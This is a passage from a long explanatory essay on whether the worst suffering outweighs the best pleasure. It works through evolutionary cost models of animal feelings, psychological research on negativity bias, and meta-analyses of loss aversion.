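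Ng also had an informal argument that doesn't depend on the proof. Most animals starve or are eaten before they can mate, and he found it hard to imagine that such a life is good on balance. Groff acknowledged that the correction doesn't directly challenge this argument. But the correction does give a reason why a high death rate might come with milder suffering.

### A simplified version

The effect of the cost function is easiest to see if a feeling's cost is its intensity raised to a power k greater than 1. Suppose an animal needs a gap of 10 between success and failure, so E + S = 10, and selection favours whatever produces this gap most cheaply. Ng points out that this problem has the same kind of solution as getting the largest gap from a fixed budget. The total cost is Eᵏ + nSᵏ, which is lowest when

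E / S = n^(1/(k − 1)).

Total suffering divided by total enjoyment is then

nS / E = n^((k − 2)/(k − 1)).

If n is greater than 1, the two totals are equal at k = 2. Suffering is greater in total when k is above 2, and enjoyment is greater when k is between 1 and 2. This agrees with the condition about squares, and Groff and Ng's counterexample is the case k = 4/3. With nine failures for every success, the results are:

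| k | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of each failure | Total suffering of the nine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 9.88 | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 6.34 | 3.66 | 32.9 |

In the middle row, feelings of +9 and −1 have a cost of 81 + 9 × 1 = 90. Raising or lowering both by one unit, to +10 and 0 or to +8 and −2, increases the cost to 100.

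At k = 3, total suffering is three times total enjoyment, although each failing animal's suffering is only a third as intense as the successful animal's enjoyment. The contrast grows with the failure rate. With 10,000 failures per success and the same k, total suffering is 100 times total enjoyment, but each failing animal's suffering is only a hundredth as intense. S never exceeds E when k and n are both above 1, so someone who takes the model as a reason to think suffering dominates nature can't also use it to support peak asymmetry.

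S would be greater than E, however, if suffering took less than 1/n of the resources needed for enjoyment of the same intensity. With nine failures per success, it would have to take less than a ninth. Groff and Ng see no reason to expect either feeling to be inherently easier to produce. They add that loss aversion doesn't show otherwise, because losses in the wild threaten survival more often than gains of the same size secure it. Animals could therefore have evolved to react more strongly to losses even if both feelings took the same resources.

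The answer also changes if the bad outcome is rarer than the good one. With one failure for every nine successes and k = 2, the numbers in the middle row swap places, so failure feels like −9 and success like +1. Ng's model treats a whole life as one success or failure, but the same mathematics works for single days. For the bird with a one in 1,000 daily chance of a hawk wound, squared costs (k = 2) give the same 999 to 1 ratio as Katja Grace's account, because both put the neutral point at the average outcome.

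Modelling days seems closer to how pain works than modelling lifetimes. An animal feels pain when it is wounded, whereas it has no single feeling that marks a failure to reproduce. But matings, like wounds, are rare, and a model that includes wounds, matings and ordinary days would have to specify how much better or worse each feels than the others. If those differences match the fitness at stake, the model mostly repeats the fitness-loss argument and its difficulties.

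### Species with more intense experience

Groff and Ng also modelled a case where intensity grows with the logarithm of cost. They based this partly on the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which says that how noticeable a change is depends on its size relative to what was there before. For example, the difference between 10 and 11 centimetre lines is about as noticeable as the difference between 100 and 110 centimetre lines. Reported life satisfaction also rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Groff said in his talk that applying either finding to the evolutionary cost of feelings is a huge leap, and that he made the assumption only to explore the model.

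In this version, a feeling that costs C has intensity ln(αC + 1), where α determines how much feeling a unit of resources can produce. Each animal has an average budget M for feelings. The solution in the paper's appendix can be written as

E = ln X and S = ln(X/n), where X = (αM + 1)(n + 1)/2.

With nine failures per success, as before, E is 2.30 and S is 0.11 when αM is 1. The nine failures together suffer 0.95, less than half of what the one success enjoys. When αM is 9, E is 3.91 and S is 1.71, so total suffering is 15.4, about four times total enjoyment. When αM is 99, total suffering is nearly six times total enjoyment. If a larger budget means more intense experience, as Groff and Ng tentatively suggest, species that feel more intensely have a worse balance of enjoyment and suffering.

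Peak enjoyment still exceeds peak suffering, however, because E minus S is always ln n, which is 2.20 for nine failures, whatever the budget. As experience becomes more intense, S rises from about 5 to 65 per cent of E in these examples, and the ratio approaches 100 per cent. The interpretation of M is also uncertain. Groff and Ng note that a larger animal might need more resources to produce the same feeling, in which case a lower α could offset its larger budget.

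A higher failure rate can shift the balance toward either suffering or enjoyment. At αM = 3, going from one failure per success to nine turns an even balance into net suffering, but at αM = 1 the same change produces net enjoyment. Groff and Ng extend the formula to species with an almost unlimited number of failures, where it gives an average net suffering of ln((αM + 1)/2) per animal. This result fails below αM = 1 because it requires S to be negative. With so small a budget, the optimum is to produce no suffering and use the whole budget for enjoyment in the rare successes. Enjoyment still exceeds suffering, but the average per animal approaches zero.

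### Whether failing animals pay for their suffering

All these versions count the resources used by suffering once for every animal that fails. But an animal that fails leaves no offspring. When a gull is eating a turtle hatchling, the energy she uses up in pain could not have gone toward reproduction. Her suffering can reduce the fitness of her genes only if it begins before her death is certain, or if it uses resources that her parents or siblings could have used.

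Survivors also have to grow and maintain the capacity to suffer. Suppose this kind of upkeep uses most of the resources, and every animal maintains the capacity to feel both E and S, whichever it ends up feeling. Each animal then uses Eᵏ + Sᵏ, which doesn't depend on n. A gap of 10 takes the fewest resources at +5 and −5, whatever the failure rate. The worst suffering and the best enjoyment are equally intense, and total suffering is n times total enjoyment. This restores Ng's original conclusion but removes the fairness he found between species. Ng mentions both energy and tissue maintenance without separating them, and the result depends on which matters more.

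Lukas Gloor's essay *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (February 2026) uses sea turtles to criticise what he calls the Evening Out Argument, the idea that selection makes a kind of suffering milder when it is very common and hard to avoid. He finds the argument plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little from protecting their limbs. Most sea turtles die young, but a hatchling that survives may live for another 50 to 80 years and needs to learn from injuries. Gloor sees no reason why hatchlings should feel less pain when birds eat them, because selection shapes pain to suit the turtles that survive.

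Selection could in principle produce turtles whose pain grew stronger with age, since many traits change as an animal matures. But selection would favour such turtles only if strong pain did hatchlings more harm than good. Strong pain seems more likely to help than harm a hatchling that might still escape.

### How much weight to give the models

Gloor also objects that the models fit feelings that reward or punish a particular outcome, such as an injury or a mating, but not feelings like hunger and fear, which direct an animal's behaviour from moment to moment. An animal that is hungry most of the time still has to look for food, so there is no reason to expect hunger to fade just because it is frequent. Groff and Ng had similarly conceded that if feelings mainly help animals to focus, the rate of reproductive failure matters less than how often an animal is in situations where focusing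 helps.

Some suffering has no function. Gloor's examples are internal parasites that a host can't remove and arthritis in animals past breeding age. Such pain can become much worse than is useful, because preventing it would reduce fitness more than tolerating it, or because selection is weak in old age. He thinks there is no equally common state of accidental bliss. An animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, whereas selection works against easy pleasure, as Christiano argued. This supports the claim that pain lasts longer than pleasure more strongly than the claim that it reaches a higher peak.

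Evolution may also be unable to find the most efficient solution. Michelle Graham, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative who responded to Groff's talk, gave the example of the human spine, which nobody designing an upright animal from scratch would choose. She said there were not yet enough data to check the model's assumptions or predictions, and recommended using such models to generate hypotheses. Veit and Browning (2021), in *Extending animal welfare science to include wild animals*, similarly criticize Ng's original paper for containing no empirical data. They add that writers on wild animals kept assuming that suffering dominates even after the correction.

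Groff had never asked readers to put much confidence in the model. When he announced the correction in 2019, Brian Tomasik replied that he and his friends had considered Ng's proof too speculative since 2006. Tomasik thought it better to watch videos of wild animals and read about their lives, though he admitted that people who do this tend to see human emotions in animals. Groff agreed that arguments like his deserve "relatively low epistemic weight". Gloor wrote his essay because he had seen people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, give such arguments more weight than that.

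The replies to Gloor were mostly about whether observing animals would work better than theory. Abraham Rowe said that wild animal welfare scientists put much less weight on these arguments than philosophers and economists do. Jim Buhler doubted that impressions from watching animals were more reliable than theory. He also proposed that selection favours suffering directly, since punishment often motivates animals better than reward. Gloor, crediting Michael St Jules, answered that animals learn to avoid punishments but keep seeking rewards, so they may end up with more rewards than punishments. Buhler replied that many painful situations can't be avoided, and that animals may need reminders of what they are avoiding.

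Nick Laing thought that the theoretical arguments made so many assumptions that he could argue any side. He suggested fitting a deer with a small camera and a fitness tracker. These could show how often a deer feeds, rests and runs from predators, which would help in estimating its overall balance of suffering and enjoyment. They would be much less useful for comparing the worst suffering with the best pleasure, because a racing heart doesn't show whether the suffering of being caught outweighs the pleasure of mating.

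## Experiments on whether bad events affect people more than good ones

Unlike deer, people can report how they feel, and psychologists have compared their reactions to good and bad events for decades. People who believe in peak asymmetry often cite two reviews of this work from 2001. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues concluded that bad events have more effect than comparable good ones in almost every area of psychology. Rozin and Royzman independently reached a similar conclusion in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* and called the tendency negativity bias.

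### What the two reviews claimed

Baumeister and colleagues call bad things stronger because they have "larger, more consistent, more multifaceted, or more lasting effects", so their claim is about influence rather than intensity. To find evidence, the reviewers wrote to a mailing list of social psychologists, received about 100 replies and used these as the starting point for a wider search. They based their case on the number of different areas with the same pattern, without calculating an average effect, and found no area in which good was consistently stronger. In the British Psychological Society's interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, one of the reviewers said other researchers had since hoped to find a genuine exception, but none seemed to turn up.

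Rozin and Royzman divide negativity bias into four parts:

- Potency: a bad event has more effect than a good one of the same objective size, as when losing $100 upsets people more than winning $100 pleases them.
- Steeper gradients: as an event gets closer, dread of a bad one grows faster than attraction to a good one.
- Dominance: a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. A cockroach can ruin a meal by touching it, but no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetising.
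- Differentiation: bad things are more varied, and people have more words for them.

They consider dominance the most robust of the four. But dominance concerns how good and bad events combine, so it could hold in a mind whose worst pain and best pleasure were equally intense. Someone might find that losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, and still feel worse than before after a day that included both.

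### Diaries, marriages and marbles

Some of the best evidence comes from diaries, because people record all the events of their day, not just the striking ones. In a 1997 study that Baumeister and colleagues describe, bad events worsened bad moods about as much as good events improved good moods, but bad events also reduced good moods, while good events didn't relieve bad ones. In another diary study, people tended to feel worse than usual on the day after a bad day, but a good day made no noticeable difference to the next. These studies suggest that bad events affect mood more broadly and for longer than good ones. But the bad events in people's lives may be bigger, so the studies don't establish that a bad event has more effect than a good one of equal size.

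Research on marriage produced some of the largest differences. Wills, Weiss and Patterson (1974) had couples report each other's behaviour and their own satisfaction every day for two weeks. Unpleasant behaviour accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in satisfaction that the researchers could explain, and pleasant behaviour for 25 per cent, even though pleasant acts were about three times as common.

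These percentages depend partly on how much each kind of behaviour varies, so they do not compare the effect of one unkind act with that of one kind act. Suppose each kindness raises a couple's satisfaction for the day by one point and each slight lowers it by one. If the number of slights varies twice as widely as the number of kindnesses, and the two vary independently, slights will explain four times as much of the variation in satisfaction.

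The psychologist John Gottman proposed that for a relationship to succeed, good interactions must outnumber bad ones by at least five to one. Baumeister and colleagues infer that bad interactions are about five times as powerful as good ones. Their figure estimates how much interactions affect a relationship, which can differ from how intense they feel. For example, an insult can end a marriage without feeling five times as intense as a hug.

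Experiments on learning can control the size of gains and losses more closely. In Costantini and Hoving (1973), some children started with an empty container and won marbles by doing well, while others started with a full one and lost marbles by doing badly. The same number of marbles was at stake for both groups. The children had to walk as slowly as possible along a board or wait as long as possible before answering, and those who stood to lose marbles held back longer. But both tasks reward caution, so the threat of a loss may have suited these tasks better than the chance of a prize.

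A larger study involved 540 children aged about six to thirteen. Some received a token when they identified a figure correctly, some heard a loud noise when they made a mistake, and some got both. The children who got only the noise learned best. Those who got both did no better than those who got only tokens, which is hard to explain if the noise simply affected children more than the token did.

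Punishment can also carry more information than reward. When there are two possible answers, a child who is told "wrong" learns which answer is right, while "right" may only mean that a mistaken theory happened to work. "Wrong" is less informative when there are more possible answers. Reducing Suffering quotes a review of a 1956 study with four categories, in which people learned equally well from either kind of feedback.

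### Matching good events with bad ones

These comparisons all depend on how the experimenter decides that a good event and a bad one are the same size. Suppose a student expects a mark of 70, and would feel −10 if she got 60, +5 if she got 80 and +10 if she got 90. An experimenter who matches events by marks will compare the 60 with the 80 and find that the bad result is stronger. One who matches them by how intense they feel will compare the 60 with the 90. If the student would still brood over the 60 a month later but would have forgotten the 90, the bad result has more influence for some reason other than its intensity.

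Psychologists who study negativity bias often want to compare good and bad events of equal intensity. Peeters and Czapinski, whose work Rozin and Royzman build on, warned that if a bad stimulus has more impact because it is more intense, that is only "a trivial intensity effect". But peak asymmetry concerns whether the worst suffering is more intense than the best pleasure, and an experiment that matches events by intensity cannot answer that.

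Matching good and bad events by objective size preserves any difference in how intensely people feel them, but it requires a common measure such as marks, marbles or money. Rozin and Royzman point out that this severely limits what researchers can test. For example, there is no such measure for working out how much massage equals a burn.

Matching pleasant and unpleasant events by ratings has the problem Linda Bartoshuk illustrated with her cup of tea. In one experiment, unpleasant pictures produced larger electrical responses in the brain than pleasant pictures rated equally extreme and arousing. This could mean that the brain responds more strongly to an unpleasant feeling than to a pleasant one of the same strength, or that the unpleasant pictures caused stronger feelings than the ratings showed.

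The comparison also depends on where the neutral point is. Esses and Zanna (1995) put people in good, neutral or bad moods and then measured their stereotypes of ethnic groups. Only the bad mood changed the stereotypes. On average, people rated their own mood 1.79 in the good group, 0.69 in the neutral group and −0.49 in the bad group. The good and bad groups differed from the neutral group by almost the same amount (1.10 and 1.18), so Baumeister and colleagues treat the two moods as equal. But if zero on the scale is the neutral point, the bad mood was barely unpleasant and the good mood was more than three times as intense, even though it had less influence.

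### Whether negativity bias is one phenomenon

In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Corns argues that psychologists should give up the general claim that bad is stronger than good, because "stronger" has come to cover almost anything a researcher can measure. Baumeister and colleagues count slow, thorough processing of bad information as a sign of its strength, and elsewhere they count fast processing as one too. Better memory for bad events counts as strength, but so can forgetting them sooner, on the reasoning that the mind must be defending itself against something powerful.

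"Good" and "bad" are also unclear. A colleague's criticism of a draft may be unpleasant to read but very useful. Corns also objects that researchers sometimes treat emotions as the effects of good and bad events, and sometimes as the good and bad things whose effects they are measuring. The claim that bad events cause stronger feelings differs from the claim that bad feelings have stronger effects, and only the first is close to peak asymmetry.

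Corns suggests other explanations for many of the findings. Learning that someone is a liar may change our opinion of them more than learning that they are kind because it is more informative. An insult from a partner may have more effect than a hug because people expect hugs. Some events, such as a serious injury, may have large effects because they change so much of a person's life, rather than because they are bad.

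These objections are convincing against a single psychological law that bad events affect people more than good ones. Other writers had begun to rely on that law. The philosopher Adam Shriver, for instance, used it to argue that pain and pleasure contribute differently to well-being. The objections are weaker against individual findings. Corns says that the general claim can never be confirmed or disconfirmed, but researchers who choose one measure in advance can get a result they did not expect. Corns also leaves room for narrower hypotheses, such as that unpleasant feelings take up more attention than pleasant ones.

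### Recent replications and re-analyses

The clearest recent exception concerns evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike a neutral thing because it appears with something good or bad. Baumeister and colleagues cited an experiment that paired new flavours with either sugar or a nasty-tasting chemical. After about twelve pairings, people disliked the flavours that came with the chemical, and they still did a week later. The sugar had no such effect. But according to Corns, the participants said the sugary substance tasted unpleasant.

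Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, re-analysed data from a meta-analysis of evaluative conditioning experiments and found no negativity bias. They noted that these experiments usually present equal numbers of good and bad things, whereas bad things are rarer in ordinary life. In new studies with 785 participants, they varied how common good and bad things were. Sperlich and Zorn (2026), in the In-Mind magazine article *Negativity Bias*, summarise the lesson as "Rare things hit harder", whether they are good or bad.

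Other findings have held up well. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 22,743 randomised trials comparing about 105,000 versions of news stories, and found that negative words increased readership. Robertson and colleagues report in *Response to Replication Report* (2025) that another team reproduced the key results and found them robust to different methods of analysis. This is strong evidence about attention but weak evidence about suffering, since people chose to read the stories.

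Evidence about the body's response to news is weaker. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) showed news clips to 1,156 people in 17 countries and measured skin conductance, which rises when people are aroused. Negative news raised it slightly, with a standardised effect of 0.042, but this was statistically significant in only nine of the countries. Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated the test with 97 people in the Netherlands, using two of the negative clips and two of the positive ones. The effect was 0.019, which could be due to chance but was also compatible with the original result. A small effect remained when the researchers combined the two sets of data.

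Participants, however, rated the good clips as more arousing than the bad ones, 6.45 against 4.76, and these ratings were almost unrelated to skin conductance. They rated the two kinds of clip about equally far from neutral. On a nine-point scale, the bad clips were 2.55 points on the unpleasant side of the midpoint and the good clips 2.34 points on the pleasant side. Whether the bad news was "stronger" therefore depends on the measure, as Corns would expect.

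*Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact*, a meta-analysis by Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, found that bad encounters between members of different social groups have more effect than good ones, especially when people have the chance and the motivation to avoid contact. Many psychologists still regard the general bias towards bad events as well established. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* (2026) describes it as present in most people and at all ages, but notes large individual differences and some evidence that older adults favour the positive.

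### Rare and varied bad events

Sperlich and Unkelbach's results fit a wider theory that bad things stand out because they are unusual. In *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias*, Unkelbach, Koch and Alves (2021) argue that bad information is less frequent and more diverse than good information. Chicago Booth's *Why Negative News Sticks in Our Minds* gives a similar explanation for why people pay more attention to bad information.

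One reason for the diversity is that many things are good only within a narrow range. A room can be too hot or too cold, and those are different problems. Another is that something may have to meet several conditions to be good, and failing any one of them spoils it. Suppose a meal has to be fresh, properly cooked and free of anything the diner is allergic to, and it meets each condition independently nine times in ten. Then 73 per cent of meals will be good, all in the same way, and the other 27 per cent can be bad in seven different ways, depending on which conditions fail.

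Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026), in *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, put this theory and its main rival into one mathematical model. According to the rival theory, people evolved to give bad things more attention because they are bad. In the model, a person meets things one after another. A thing is good if contact with it makes survival more likely than avoiding it does, and bad if contact makes survival less likely. If the middle of a range is safest and most things fall near the middle, bad things are more varied, usually rarer, and tend to affect survival more. Both theories then predict that people will attend more to the bad, so ordinary experience is not enough to distinguish them.

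Freyer and colleagues propose a video game in which a spaceship must touch helpful falling objects and avoid harmful ones. Experimenters could make the helpful objects rare and the harmful ones common, then see which objects players recognise best.

Baumeister and colleagues had considered a similar possibility. Most of their evidence came from Americans and Western Europeans, whose lives contain many good events, and they thought single good events might have more power over people living in desperate times. If so, negativity bias partly reflects people's surroundings and would not show that minds are capable of more pain than pleasure. Surprise might still make feelings more intense, as the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues. That would resemble Katja Grace's suggestion that minds measure good and bad relative to what they expect, and it would intensify rare pleasures as well as rare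 pains.

### Most moods are mildly good

People feel good more often than they feel bad, even though bad events affect them more. Baumeister and colleagues accept that most people are largely happy, and explain that good events outnumber bad ones by enough to outweigh them. Thomas and Diener (1990) compared people's records of their moods with their later estimates, and found that good moods were much more frequent than bad ones and that people underestimated how often they had been in a good mood. Rozin and Royzman cite evidence that people treat fairly neutral things as slightly positive, and that bad things don't have more effect than good ones when both are weak.

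This evidence counts against the claim that bad experiences happen more often, at least among the people psychologists usually study. It also makes intensity harder to measure. Suppose a man's usual mood is +2. An insult takes him down to −3, and a compliment takes him up to +4. The insult changed his mood by five points and the compliment by only two, so a researcher would conclude that the bad event was stronger. Yet the good feeling was more intense, because it was further from neutral. And if his scale stops at +5, no event can raise his mood by more than three points.

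### From everyday events to extremes

The evidence that bad events affect people more than good ones is strongest for attention and mood. Besides the news trials, Rozin and Royzman describe an experiment by Pratto and John (1991), who asked people to name the colours of words. People took longer when the word described an undesirable trait than a desirable one, apparently because its meaning distracted them, and they later remembered more of the undesirable traits. The difference remained when the two sets of words were equally extreme. The overall evidence on memory is mixed. In two studies, people asked to recall an important emotional event chose a bad one about four times as often as a good one, but other researchers have found that people remember pleasant events better. Baumeister and colleagues think that bad events affect memory more at first and that people later play them down.

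Nearly all these experiments used mild events, for ethical reasons. Freyer and colleagues point out that no experiment can come close to reproducing the difference between finding food while starving and suddenly facing a deadly threat.

The reviews come closest to discussing extreme experiences when they cover trauma. Baumeister and colleagues note that a single episode of sexual abuse can harm someone for years, and doubt that any single good experience can help as much. They take the lack of a positive counterpart to trauma as further evidence that bad is stronger. Corns answers that revelations and epiphanies might be counterparts, and that psychologists may have neglected them. Even if no good experience has such lasting effects, the duration of an experience's effects is a poor guide to its intensity. A kidney stone might leave Vera much as she was before, while a few seconds at gunpoint,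 without physical pain, could trouble someone for the rest of their life.

People also cannot reliably judge extreme experiences by imagining them. Gilbert and colleagues (1998) found that people overestimate how much future events will affect them, more so for bad events than for good ones. This could help explain why someone would refuse to endure five minutes of agony in exchange for five minutes of bliss.

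If bad feelings have a steeper gradient than good ones, meaning that they grow faster as events become more serious, a small difference in everyday life could become a large one at the extremes. This is the most direct argument from mild events to extreme ones. The main evidence is an experiment from the 1940s in which Brown measured how hard rats pulled towards food or away from the site of an electric shock at different points in an alley. The force changed more steeply with distance from the shock than with distance from the food. But the psychologist Neal Miller suggested that this was because fear depends on how close the shock is, whereas a rat is about equally hungry anywhere in the alley. Rozin and Royzman add that responses to bad things may reach their maximum very quickly, in which case the steep part covers only a small range. A good feeling that grew more slowly could then catch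 up or even become stronger.

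## Loss aversion in choices and in feelings

Money is one of the few things that let researchers match good and bad events by size. Psychologists and economists have used it for decades to study loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Their best-known result is that losses count about twice as much. This result is evidence for peak asymmetry only if people avoid losses because losses feel worse than equal gains feel good, and if what holds for small losses also holds for the worst experiences a mind can have.

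### Prospect theory and lambda

Most estimates of loss aversion rely on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) based it on the answers of students and university faculty to hypothetical questions, such as whether they would rather have 450 Israeli pounds for certain or an even chance of winning 1,000. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argue that people normally think of small amounts of money as gains and losses, rather than in terms of how wealthy they will end up. The theory therefore measures value from a reference point, which is often what a person has now.

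Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give the value of gaining or losing an amount x as

v = x^α for a gain, and v = −λ × x^β for a loss.

The exponents α and β are usually below 1, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before. Lambda (λ) measures loss aversion. A person with a lambda of 2 gives losses double weight, while one with a lambda of 1 treats gains and losses alike. Someone whose lambda is below 1 is loss tolerant.

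Suppose a friend offers Vera a coin toss in which she wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails. On average, she would gain $25. But if her lambda is 2 and both exponents are 1, she values the loss at −200 and the win at +150, which averages −25. She refuses, and would accept the bet only if the prize were more than $200.

An older explanation from economists for why people turn down gambles is that money matters less to people the more they have. But this effect is tiny for small sums. If Vera has $20,000 and her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, losing $100 lowers it by only 0.5 per cent more than winning $100 raises it, so she should risk $100 on the toss for a prize of $101. Tversky and Kahneman considered the difference in how people weigh gains and losses far too large for this kind of explanation.

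### How large lambda is

The most famous estimate comes from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, whom Tversky and Kahneman paid $25 each regardless of what they chose. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. After also estimating how the students responded to probabilities and to larger amounts, Tversky and Kahneman arrived at a median lambda of 2.25.

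Some of their questions show why the reference point matters. In one, students compared two coin tosses. The first would lose them $20 or win them $50, and the second would lose them $50 or win them a larger prize. To make up for the extra $30 they might lose, the students wanted to win $62 more on the second toss than on the first. When the researchers added $70 to every amount, so that the worst outcome was a gain of $20, the students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference.

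Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles dated 1992 to 2017. The mean lambda was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. In a working-paper version (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), individual estimates ranged from 0.04 to 23.46. Of the 185 studies they identified in the articles, 154 used money and only two used health.

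Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a much lower average of 1.31. According to Brown and colleagues, Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments with gambles that mixed gains and losses, and only if they could get the original data, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They also fitted the same model to all the data, whereas Brown and colleagues mostly used the figures that researchers had reported.

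*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the idea that nearly everyone is loss averse. It reports three surveys of representative samples of the US population, with 3,000 people in total and real money at stake, in which about half were loss tolerant. In one survey, 60 per cent of people accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, although the gamble loses a dollar on average. Only 28 per cent of a group of students accepted it. Chapman and colleagues had asked 87 experts to predict both results. On average, the experts predicted that 31 per cent of the students would accept, which was nearly right, but that only 30 per cent of the general public would.

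A general taste for gambling doesn't seem to explain this. When there was nothing to lose, only 39 per cent of the public preferred a 50 per cent chance of $15 to a certain $5.90, even though the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. Many people therefore avoided risk when choosing between gains but accepted it when facing losses.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from who took part in the studies. About half of the studies Brown and colleagues examined used people at universities. Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. When they gave students and the public the same kind of test, 16 to 32 per cent of the students were loss tolerant, compared with 47 to 57 per cent of the public.

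But an earlier survey of a general population found a median lambda of 2.38. Chapman and colleagues point out that none of its 56 gambles would lose money on average. Someone with a lambda of 0.8 would accept some losing gambles, but had no chance to do so in this survey. Chapman and colleagues avoided the problem by including several losing gambles and choosing each new question based on a person's earlier answers.

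Many experiments use lists of gambles that make lambda look larger than it is. Researchers might offer an even chance of winning $100 or losing an amount that rises from $10 to $100 over the list. They then divide the $100 prize by the smallest loss a person rejects. Someone who rejects every gamble gets a lambda of 10, but no answer can produce an equally extreme result in the other direction. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, calculate that people who answered such a list at random would have an average lambda of 3.47.

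Zeif and Yechiam tested how much the choice of gambles affects measured loss aversion. They first used another team's list, on which most of the losses were smaller than the gain, and 23 per cent of people accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same small amount. Average lambda was 1.59 when the losses increased steadily and 1.32 when the gambles came in random order. They then offered a $6 gain with losses spread evenly around it, from $4 to $8. This time 51 per cent accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, and average lambda was 0.92.

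Wording also affected lambda, which averaged 1.00 when people had to accept or reject a gamble and 0.84 when they chose between the gamble and getting nothing. Rejecting an offer leaves things as they are, so people who just prefer not to change anything will seem loss averse. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, had already noted that small changes in how researchers present a choice can make loss aversion disappear.

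Estimates of lambda also depend on whether researchers use the mean or the median. If one person has a lambda of 2 and another has a lambda of 0.5, their biases are equal and opposite, but the mean is 1.25. A few people with very high lambdas can raise the mean a lot. Brown and colleagues found 85 cases in which researchers had reported both the mean and the median for the same group. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71.

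In some models, lambda even depends on the unit of currency. Suppose a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.8 and a loss of x dollars a value of −2 × x^0.9, so that lambda is 2. If a researcher records the same choices in cents, the same model fits them equally well with a lambda of 1.26. This can't happen when gains and losses have the same exponent, and many researchers assume that they do.

It is less clear how lambda changes with the amount at stake. With evenly spread losses, Zeif and Yechiam found an average lambda of 1.16 when losses averaged $40 and 1.54 for amounts around $100. They conclude that loss aversion appears only when losses are large. But Bleichrodt and L'Haridon found loss aversion both at low stakes and at stakes 200 times higher, where it was if anything slightly weaker.

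### Loss aversion in restaurants

Emami Namini and Kapoor (2025) studied managers at two large restaurants in a Canadian chain, using data from 2008 to 2010, in *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (*Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*, published online January 2026). During each shift, the managers decided when to stop giving new customers to a waiter, which affects how long the restaurant has to pay the waiter. Emami Namini and Kapoor took profit on the same day of the previous week as the reference point, and reasoned that loss-averse managers would respond more strongly to a further fall in profit below that level than to an equal change above it.

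Emami Namini and Kapoor estimated a lambda of 4.2 overall, 9.5 on slow days and 0.27 on busy days. These estimates are unreliable because they come from dividing the managers' response to losses by their response to gains. The response to gains was so close to zero that it could have been due to chance, and on slow days it was slightly negative. Dividing by a number so close to zero can produce almost any result. The data are better evidence that managers responded to losses than that they gave losses four or nine times as much weight as gains.

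Emami Namini and Kapoor also interviewed 107 restaurant owners and managers in the Netherlands in 2016, asking them to imagine an even chance of a €200,000 profit or a loss. The median lambda was 1.6, in line with many laboratory studies, but the mean was 10.1 because a few people had high values, up to 260.

With stakes this high, the older explanation of caution matters again. Suppose an owner has €250,000 in total, her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, and she has no special dislike of losses. The method used in the interviews would still give her a lambda of 1.34. Emami Namini and Kapoor acknowledge that their interviews cannot cleanly separate loss aversion from a general dislike of risk.

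Lambda was higher among people with more experience. Repeated losses may have made them more loss averse, or loss-averse owners may have been more likely to stay in business. In the second case, the restaurant trade selects for caution much as evolution might.

### Whether losses feel worse

All these estimates come from choices, which depend on how people expect to feel. If Vera expects a $100 loss to feel like −20 and a $100 win to feel like +10, she will behave as if her lambda were 2. But if the win does feel like +10 and the loss only feels like −10, she feels both equally strongly and had overestimated how bad the loss would feel.

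Some evidence suggests that people make this mistake. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, cite work by Kermer, Driver-Linn, Wilson and Gilbert, who found that people predict much more pain from losses than pleasure from gains, but that the feelings themselves are closer to equal. This fits Gilbert's earlier finding that people overestimate the effect of future events, especially bad ones. The gap between predicted and actual feelings is a serious problem for inferring feelings from lambda.

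Some studies that ask people directly about their feelings find that losses feel stronger than gains, while others find the opposite or no difference. Mellers and colleagues, in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking in Judged Emotions*, suggest that the result depends on people's starting point. The pain of a loss was greater than the pleasure of a gain when the starting point was pleasant, but smaller when it was painful.

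Prospect theory can produce this pattern even if people give gains and losses equal weight. Suppose the strength of a gambler's feeling is the square root of the number of dollars he is ahead or behind. When he is $100 ahead, he feels +10. Winning another $100 takes him to +14.1, while losing $100 takes him to 0, so the loss changes his feeling more than twice as much as the win. When he is $100 behind, he feels −10. Losing another $100 takes him to −14.1, while winning $100 takes him to 0, so now the win has the larger effect.

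The gambler's best and worst feelings are still equally intense. A big change in feeling doesn't have to end in an intense feeling, as with the insulted man whose usual mood was +2.

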